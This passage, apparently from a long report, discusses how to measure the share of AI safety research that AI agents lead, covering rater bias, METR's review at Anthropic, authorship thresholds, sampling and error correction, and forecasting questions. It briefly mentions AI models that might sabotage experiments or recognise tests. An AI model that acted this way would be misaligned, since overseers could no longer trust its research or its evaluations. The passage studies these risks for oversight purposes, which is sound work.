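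#### Claude as the rater of Claude's work

Claude models rated work done by Claude, so they might overrate an agent's contribution or accept a confident progress report at face value. The agents being assessed may also have written some of the records. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work and the lack of standard methods.

A modest rating bias could considerably change the share of work classified as level 4 or higher. Suppose the raters mistakenly classified one in ten level 3 tasks as level 4. With 90% of the work at level 3 or higher, a true share of about 19% at level 4 or higher would then appear as 26%.

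A constant bias in the ratings is unlikely to explain most of the rise. If the same raters had made the same mistake in February, and at least a tenth of the work was at level 3, that month's figure would have exceeded 1%. A change in the raters or the records could explain more of the rise, for instance if staff began recording their agents' work in more detail.

The best test would be to have people outside Anthropic rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. They would need access to confidential records, and Anthropic has so far given outsiders such access for a related question.

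### METR's review inside Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks between mid-August and late October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It used internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

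Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less through fully autonomous contributions. METR also saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's full passage in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

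This is compatible with the index. METR contrasts assistance with full autonomy, so its "assistance" can include AI-led work at level 4. Epoch's level 2 is also called "assists", and a reader who equated the two would greatly underestimate the AI's role.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

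Employees' own estimates were much higher. Those who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. It could still be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, all the work together would take about half as long. The two figures also have different starting points, since Anthropic's staff already used AI before October 2025. But the gap is a good reason not to measure how much research AI has taken over by how much faster researchers feel it makes them.

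Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details would help other companies go faster.

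A company's account of its own automation may also understate it. According to KSL, METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August and concluded that the report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The company has reasons to lean in both directions, because a high figure can impress investors and a low one can postpone the precautions that a threshold would trigger.

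METR's review covers how fast models gain capabilities, so it doesn't supply what the index lacks on safety research. Lorica notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, but a lot of safety research has no clear answers.

### Research that people can check only by argument

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes research that people can check by experiment or formal proof from conceptual research, which they have to judge mostly by argument. For example, people can test by experiment whether a new training method reduces sycophancy on a benchmark, but they have to rely largely on argument to judge whether passing that benchmark is good evidence about a much more capable model, which might recognise the test.

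Chen and colleagues deliberately worked on the first kind. They chose failures with public benchmarks because they could measure success, and because an agent's errors are less likely to go unnoticed when a benchmark shows whether a repair works. They contrast this work with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge, and warn that their results may not extend to such open-ended research.

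However, including an experiment doesn't by itself make research easy to automate. The two papers that experts rejected in Kirgis and colleagues' test were empirical, and the agents that produced them also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Those agents started with only a question and had to decide what would count as a good answer, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents received a score after every attempt. The studies also differed in the time allowed and the number of agents, among other ways, so the comparison only suggests that current agents do best when someone else has already defined success.

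Safety papers by other AI systems have also been on measurable subjects. Zochi's paper and the one from Agents4Science were both about jailbreaks, where a researcher can count successes and failures. Two papers are too few to establish a pattern, but neither is evidence that AI can do conceptual safety research.

Formal proof falls between the two kinds. A computer can check a theorem about, say, when an agent would allow people to switch it off, but not whether the theorem's "agent" resembles any system a company might build. In the mathematics examples, people had to confirm that a formal statement matched the original question. In safety research the original question is often vague, so that check may be most of the work.

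Conceptual papers are also harder to place on the scales. They usually have no code or experiments, so two of the seven stages don't apply, and analysis and writing are hard to separate. In an empirical paper, a model can draft the text from finished results without affecting what the experiments found. But when a model turns a researcher's half-page of notes into a ten-page argument, it has to supply missing steps, choose examples and answer objections. The rater has to count this as AI involvement in the research as well as the writing.

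Suppose a researcher notes that a chatbot trained to agree with its users might also agree if asked to help hide its own faults. She asks a model to develop the thought into a paper. The model distinguishes three ways this could happen and argues that only one is dangerous. She finds the argument convincing and changes a few sentences. On the Agents4Science checklist, the idea might be a B or a C, and the analysis and writing would both be a D. If she had drawn the three distinctions herself and dictated the argument, the analysis would be an A, although the text could be identical. Only the notes and the conversation would show the difference, because there are no experiment logs.

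Checking such a paper also takes judgement. Someone can rerun a training program to see whether the score changes, but the chatbot argument may be flawed even if a reader finds no flaw in it. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to slip past human reviewers in this situation.

Even experimental safety research can lack the quick feedback that Chen and colleagues' agents had. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to test. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Chen and colleagues' agents could try a method in half an hour, so they could make hundreds of attempts. If each attempt took three days, five agents working in parallel would need about 90 days to make 150 attempts.

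## Choosing which level counts as AI-authored, and counting

Once a rater knows what the AI did at each stage of a paper, deciding whether to count the paper requires a threshold, the lowest level of AI involvement that counts as AI-authored. If the aim is to measure how far AI has automated safety research, the threshold should pass three tests. First, the share of papers that meet it must still be able to change, because a share stuck at 0% or 100% is useless. Second, an outsider must be able to tell whether a paper meets it. Third, AI must have replaced a large part of the human work in the papers that meet it.

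### Six possible thresholds

| Threshold | Can the share still change? | Can an outsider observe it? | Does it track human work replaced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| any AI use | hardly, in machine learning | fairly well where a statement is compulsory | no |
| AI-written code | yes, for now | partly | partly |
| AI-run experiments | yes | rarely without logs | partly, and only in empirical papers |
| AI-led work with human supervision | yes | with difficulty | yes |
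| AI-led work where the AI also chose the question | yes | with great difficulty | yes, but hardly better than the threshold above |
| no human changes at all | yes, from close to zero | only if the raw output is public | poorly |

Counting **any AI use** takes the least judgement because nobody has to decide whether a model polished a paragraph or drafted it. It also includes small uses whose influence would be impossible to trace. All 159 sampled statements from ICLR 2027 reported some use, so there is little left to measure, though a few years ago the count would have shown how quickly researchers were taking up chatbots. It also doesn't distinguish between correcting a comma and producing a new proof.

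The main argument for using **AI-written code** as the threshold is that programming takes up much of the time behind an empirical paper. AI-written code may also become easier to observe. Chan and colleagues mention a standard for labelling it that Cursor, a maker of programming tools, proposed in 2026. But it is hard to decide how much code is enough. If one plotting script qualifies, the share of papers counted as AI-authored will soon be close to 100%, and if only a whole codebase does, raters need records that few authors publish.

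Setting the threshold at **AI-run experiments** separates agents from chatbots, since a chatbot can write a program but can't run it, read the error message and try again. Anyone with the log can also check whether the agent ran the commands. But outsiders seldom see the log, and ICLR's list of tasks to report doesn't include running experiments. If humans designed every comparison, an agent that launched the runs may have saved them only a few days. Purely mathematical and conceptual papers could never count, because they have no experiments.

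**AI-led work**, in which the AI does most of the research from a high-level request, comes closest to what people want to know when they ask how much research AI has taken over. Human review doesn't disqualify a paper, for the reasons given earlier. The drawback is that raters must judge from a person's messages whether they supervised the work or directed it step by step.

The argument for also requiring that **the AI chose the question** comes from a warning by Chan and colleagues that AI could do almost every task in a field while progress still depended on one that only people did, such as setting the direction. Automating that last task could speed up research dramatically but hardly change most measures of automation. A count that required the AI to have chosen the question would reflect the change. However, an idea often comes from a remark in a conversation that nobody saved. Choosing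 a question is also a matter of degree, since a person who says "work on sycophancy" has chosen part of it. And a question that took two days to think of is a small share of a project that took months, however important the question was.

The **no human changes** threshold avoids arguments about degree, because anyone with the raw output can compare it with the published paper. It is strict but achievable, since The AI Scientist's successful workshop paper met it. That paper ranked in the top 45% of the workshop's submissions, according to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*. But correcting even one wrong number removes a paper from the count, so researchers who check for errors are more likely to have their papers excluded. Venue rules can also lower the count. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference did not allow purely AI-written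 papers, so anyone who submitted one had a reason to hide it.

Of the six levels, AI-led work with human supervision is the best for measuring automation. It is harder to observe than AI-written code, but even a rough count of it would tell us more about automation than a precise count of papers with AI-written code. Whoever counts these papers could also record whether each one's research question came from the AI, or mark it "unknown".

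#### Applying the threshold to a whole paper

An AI may have led only some stages of a paper. A workable rule is to count the paper as AI-authored if the AI led every stage between choosing the question and writing the text: design, coding, running experiments and analysis. Each of these stages must score 4 or 5 on Epoch's rubric. Stages that the paper doesn't have don't count, so the rule applies to the proof in a mathematics paper and to the argument in a conceptual one.

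A paper can count as AI-authored even if people supplied the question, wrote the text and checked the result. The eigenweights paper therefore counts, even though Feng wrote the final version. A paper in which a model wrote up a year of human experiments does not count.

This rule rates a paper by its least automated stage, so the count could stay near zero even if AI took over everything except the design of the comparisons. Whoever does the counting should therefore also publish the rating for each stage.

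### The same 159 papers at each threshold

The choice of threshold matters far more than any refinement of the method. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* sorted its 159 statements by the most that the AI did, so adding up the groups from the top gives a share for each cut-off:

| A paper counts if its authors reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| any AI use | 159 | 100% |
| help with code, or more | 98 | 62% |
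| help with research, or more | 61 | 38% |
| agent work | 24 | 15% |
| an AI author | 0 | 0% |

Someone could use these papers to claim that AI is involved in all machine-learning research or that it has written none of it. Even the count of zero is uncertain, because a sample of this size could easily contain no AI-authored papers even if they made up 1% or 2% of submissions.

The figures are all unchecked self-reports, and they describe machine learning in general, not safety research. They also fit the six thresholds only loosely. A paper in the group for research help may contain no AI-written code, and the agent group includes papers in which the AI worked independently only on the literature. Based on their statements, fewer than 24 papers would probably qualify under the rule for AI-led papers. But the agent group probably misses some papers whose authors understated the AI's role.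 If ten papers from the lower groups belonged in the agent group, its share would rise from 15% to 21%.

Statements of AI use from real papers show how the thresholds apply to single papers. Kirgis and colleagues report using AI for copyediting, formatting, coding assistance and log analysis. The agents they studied ran hundreds of experiments, but this doesn't affect the paper's rating because the agents were the subject of the research. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* attributes the core ideas and design decisions to its authors. Claude helped design the experiments, wrote the code, assisted with the analysis and drafted the text.

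*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), a paper about AI coding agents, is the hardest to place. Its authors describe language models as a "compiler" that carries out work under the researchers' constraints. They supplied the theory, the experimental framework and the hypotheses, rewrote all of the main text and reviewed the code. But to choose one experimental protocol, they used a pipeline that started with a few hypotheses it was given and autonomously analysed data, interpreted results and refined hypotheses.

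| Threshold | Kirgis and colleagues | *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* | *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| any AI use | yes | yes | yes |
| AI-written code | probably | yes | yes |
| AI-run experiments | none reported | unknown | probably, for at least one step |
| AI-led work | no | no | no, apart from one step |
| AI-led, AI chose the question | no | no | no |
| no human changes | no | no | no |

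The rule excludes the third paper because people designed the experiments as a whole, although a rater who noticed only the autonomous pipeline might call it AI-led.

### Which papers to include

Counting AI-led safety papers also requires defining a safety paper. Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety covers work "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects". It leaves out security, misuse, policy and general capability tests, among other subjects.

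The definition still leaves hard cases. Zochi's paper was about jailbreaking, or getting chatbots to break their rules, which looks like misuse, but Arb Research includes defences against jailbreaks. A study of social bias in current chatbots may or may not be relevant to future systems. The people counting should settle such cases in writing before anyone looks at how the authors used AI.

An automatic classifier can narrow the list, but a person needs to confirm each paper in the sample. Suppose 800 of 10,000 submissions are safety papers, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of them and 95% of the rest. It will select 760 safety papers and 460 others, so more than a third of the papers it selects will not be safety papers.

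ICLR is the best place to start because its submissions and their AI-use sections are public. It also reveals authors' names after review, even for rejected papers, according to its 2027 submission policies, so a rater can write to them for records. If ICLR also released authors' answers on the submission form, anyone could compare those answers with the papers.

But a conference count will not represent the whole field. Machine-learning conferences favour experiments, and *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is most optimistic about automating work that people can check by experiment or formal methods, so the AI-led share at ICLR is probably higher than in safety research as a whole. Arb Research also covers preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, where researchers publish much of the conceptual work. These should be counted separately, because most have no compulsory AI-use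 statement.

The AI-authored share of all machine learning papers is a poor substitute for the share in safety research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does. If that is even partly right, the overall share will overstate the automation of safety research.

### Rating a sample

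With the definition and venue settled, the count can proceed in six steps:

1. Fix the list of safety papers on a date announced in advance.
2. Draw a random sample.
3. Have two people rate every stage of each paper independently, noting the evidence and entering "unknown" where there is none.
4. Have a third person settle disagreements, and report how often the first two agreed, corrected for chance.
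5. Ask the authors of a smaller random group for their logs and version histories, to find out how often the ratings were wrong.
6. Publish the ratings with the total.

If about 15% of papers are AI-led, a sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 25% between two years, a team needs to read about 250 papers from each year, which is manageable even for a small team.

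Two raters help with ambiguous wording, but they can agree and still be wrong, for instance if the authors described an agent as an assistant. Only the fifth step can detect this kind of error.

### Correcting for error

Two numbers describe how well a count identifies AI-led papers. **Sensitivity** is the share of truly AI-led papers that it identifies as AI-led. **Specificity** is the share of all other papers that it correctly leaves out. The observed share combines the AI-led papers it catches with the other papers it includes by mistake:

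observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the count finds 15%. The inputs below are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured either number for AI-led research.

| Sensitivity | True share if specificity is 95% | True share if specificity is 99% |
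|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 16% |
| 60% | 18% | 24% |
| 30% | 40% | 48% |

The middle figure in the first column would mean that 182 of every 1,000 papers are AI-led. The count correctly includes 60% of these, or 109, and wrongly includes 5% of the other 818, or 41, for a total of 150, the observed 15%. If it correctly included only 30% of AI-led papers, 400 of the 1,000 would have to be AI-led to produce the same total.

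Specificity matters just as much when the observed share is low. If specificity were 85%, the formula would give a true share of zero, because false positives alone could account for all 150 papers.

The audit in the fifth step gives only rough estimates of the inputs. If it finds 20 AI-led papers and the raters had identified 12 of them, the estimated sensitivity would be 60%, but with so few papers, anything from about 36% to 81% would be compatible with the result. With a specificity of 95%, the true share could then be anywhere from 13% to 32%. The audit will probably also miss some AI-led papers, because authors who hid an agent are the least likely to hand over its logs.

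The papers in an audit should come from the same pool as the papers in the count. In the NeurIPS test of an AI-text detector, described earlier, they did not. With text windows of about 100 words, the detector gave scores of at least 90% to seven of the ten papers that ChatGPT had written and to 12.7% of real submissions. Assuming no false positives, the formula would give 12.7 / 0.7, or about 18%, far below the default setting's 42.7%. This is probably because many real submissions mixed human and AI text, and ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT did not show how the detector would treat them.

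Sensitivity can also change from year to year, so each year's count needs its own audit. If the true share stayed at 18% but sensitivity rose from 30% to 60% because authors became more open about using AI, the observed share would rise from about 9.5% to 15%. Someone would probably misreport this as a sharp increase in automation.

### Forecasting questions

On forecasting platforms, people estimate the chance of an event, sometimes betting money on it. Each question needs rules for deciding the outcome, and these rules show which thresholds people have managed to define.

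The simplest rules count a paper as AI-authored if its byline lists an AI. Kalshi's *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025?* (2025) required a paper at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR "that lists an AI as an author". It excluded preprints and resolved No. Metaculus' *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* covers the same conferences up to 2028, and 118 forecasters put the chance at 63%. Anyone can check a byline, but a conference could make the answer Yes by changing its authorship rules, even if people did research the same way as before.

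Manifold's *Will a paper solely authored by an AI research agent* added a test of importance. The paper had to have an AI as its only author, appear in a peer-reviewed journal and receive 100 citations by the end of 2025. Since journals don't accept AI authors and citations take time to accumulate, a No would have been very weak evidence that AI hadn't written an important paper.

Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published* (2022) asks when such a paper will appear in one of the 50 top-ranked scientific journals. Its 23 forecasters gave a median date of September 2028, with half of the probability between December 2025 and June 2033. That range partly reflects uncertainty about AI, but "AI-written" could also mean anything from drafting the text to producing the paper end to end.

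The closest thing to a count of AI-led work is a Manifold prediction market, *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* Three judges will examine the top 20 AI papers of December 2026. A paper qualifies if an AI agent carried out the whole project from one high-level goal and the human contribution would fit into fewer than ten short instructions. The market resolves to Yes if at least ten papers qualify. Traders gave this an 11% chance.

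This is a sensible description of AI-led work, and its examples help. A person who adds "also try it on math" is supervising, while one who rewrites prompts every few minutes is not. But the question doesn't define the "top 20" papers, and two of the three judges had yet to be named. The judges also may not have access to the prompts, so they may have to guess how many instructions the person gave, and that number doesn't measure how important the instructions were.

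The 63% and the 11% are compatible because the 63% concerns one name on one paper, while the 11% concerns how at least half of a group of leading papers were produced.

A question about safety research could combine the strengths of both kinds:

> Will at least 20% of the AI safety papers submitted to ICLR 2028 be AI-led, according to their authors? Safety papers are those that meet Arb Research's definition of technical AI safety. After the submission deadline, the organiser publishes a list of them and draws 250 at random, or takes all of them if there are fewer. A paper is AI-led if an AI, working from a high-level request, did most of the work at each of four stages (design, coding, running the experiments and analysis) while people only supervised, corrected and approved. People may still have supplied the question, written the text and checked the results. Two raters with no stake in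 the outcome judge each paper using only its text, its AI-use section and any records the authors link to, and a third rater settles disagreements. They ignore stages the paper doesn't have, and if the evidence for any other stage is unclear, the paper is not AI-led. The organiser publishes every rating by 30 June 2028. The question resolves Yes if at least 20% of the sample is AI-led, and is void if ICLR no longer requires an AI-use section or the raters' kappa is below 0.6.

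The question uses the observed share because traders could keep disputing the inputs for a correction. Traders are therefore forecasting what authors will disclose, which may be much less than what agents do. The 20% threshold is arbitrary, and a platform that accepts numerical forecasts could ask for the share itself. Raters should first test the rules on about 30 papers from ICLR 2027, since a question with untested definitions may well be voided.

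### Three objections to counting papers

#### Cheap papers

If agents can produce papers for a few dollars, the number of AI-led papers may rise sharply without AI replacing any researchers. Suppose a field publishes 850 human-led papers and 150 AI-led ones in one year, and the next year people write 850 again while agents produce 1,500. The AI-led share rises from 15% to 64%.

In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel assumes that a mediocre paper may soon take almost no human effort and suggests, among other ideas, a journal that accepts only printed copies sent by post. ICLR already limits authors to one paper for 2027 if nobody on the team is qualified to review for the conference. Such a rule can also change the count of AI-authored papers, since it may exclude more AI-led papers than human-led ones.

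The objection is correct that the share of papers doesn't measure the share of work. Reporting the numbers of AI-led and human-led papers separately would help, because it would distinguish a surge in AI-led papers from a fall in human-led ones. A second count of only accepted papers would also help, since acceptance filters out some of the worst. Neither fully solves the problem, so the count should be accompanied by measures of human labour.

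#### Unpublished work

Much safety research never becomes a paper. Arb Research warns that its picture is off by an unknown amount because it uses only public information. It also says it mostly captures work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about.

The resulting bias could go either way. AI companies have the strongest models before anyone else and may use them on internal safety work that outsiders never see, which would make a public count too low. But the missing work also includes early, unclear thinking that agents may not be able to do, which would make the count too high. The sample contains no unpublished papers, so no formula can correct for this bias. The result is therefore best described as a share of published safety research.

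#### Publishing to the metric

A laboratory that wanted to look advanced could have agents write many small safety papers, or split one project into five papers. One that feared regulation could describe its agents as assistants. Chan and colleagues note that their own measures could be distorted in this second way, since companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention.

Random sampling doesn't protect against this, because the extra papers are in the pool too. Reporting the share with and without the largest contributors would help, as would combining papers from the same project. The records requested for the audit make false descriptions riskier. There is little reason to manipulate such a count today because nothing depends on it, but that would change if a government or an investor began to use it.

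### Measures that do not use papers

Of the 14 measures that Chan and colleagues propose, four concern only human oversight, such as how often an AI tries to sabotage an experiment. The other ten bear on how much of the work AI does or could do:

| Measure | Possible sign of automation | Main weakness | Ease of collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| tests on research tasks | AI does well alone | tests leave out vague goals and long projects | high |
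| trials of humans, AI and mixed teams | AI alone beats mixed teams | costly, and results depend on the people's skill | moderate |
| computing needed for a given score | it falls quickly | the cause may not be AI research | moderate to high |
| staff surveys | researchers report large speed-ups | people misjudge their own productivity | high |
| AI's role in major decisions | people adopt AI recommendations unchanged | subjective, and companies would want it secret | low to moderate |
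| researchers' use of time | more time goes to directing and reviewing AI | misses thinking away from the screen | moderate |
| number of researchers | fewer people do the work | funding and strategy also affect hiring | moderate to high |
| distribution of computing power | more goes to internal AI use | depends on efficiency and on outside demand | moderate to high |
| computing as a share of research spending | it rises relative to wages | one large training run has the same effect | high |
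| lists of what AI may do without approval | AI may take important actions alone | practice may differ from the written rules | moderate to high |

Outsiders can count papers, and the count has the further advantage of covering universities and independent researchers as well as the large laboratories. Chan and colleagues suggest that, of the ten, third parties could begin by estimating the distribution of computing power and the number of researchers from public sources.

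Most of the other measures would better show whether AI had replaced human work. If software recorded that safety researchers now spend half their time reviewing what agents produce, that would be direct evidence that their jobs had changed, however many papers they published. Headcount can mislead, because AI can make people's labour more valuable as long as some tasks still need them. A company might therefore hire more researchers while automating much of what they used to do.

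The spending measure is the easiest to calculate. If a safety team spends $6 million on staff and $4 million on computing, its computing share is 40%. If agents then double the computing bill, the share rises to 57% with no change in staff. But a reader couldn't tell from the share alone whether the money went to agents or to a larger experiment run by people.

To compare safety with capabilities research, Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start with staff surveys and tests on research tasks, because both can separate the two kinds of work. Existing tests mostly cover software engineering, so someone would first have to write more for safety. For the survey, companies would need only a few extra questions to ask the safety team and the team that trains new models how much time AI saves them on each task. Researchers' estimates may be far too high, as they probably were at Anthropic,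 but if both teams overestimate to a similar degree, the difference between their estimates is still informative.

Most of these measures also lag behind events, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, and papers lag further because the work was finished months before the conference and rating takes time. By the time a count showed that agents led a third of safety research, the true share might be much higher. Surveys and time records can be weeks old instead of a year, so they are better for early warning, and the papers can be used to check them afterwards.
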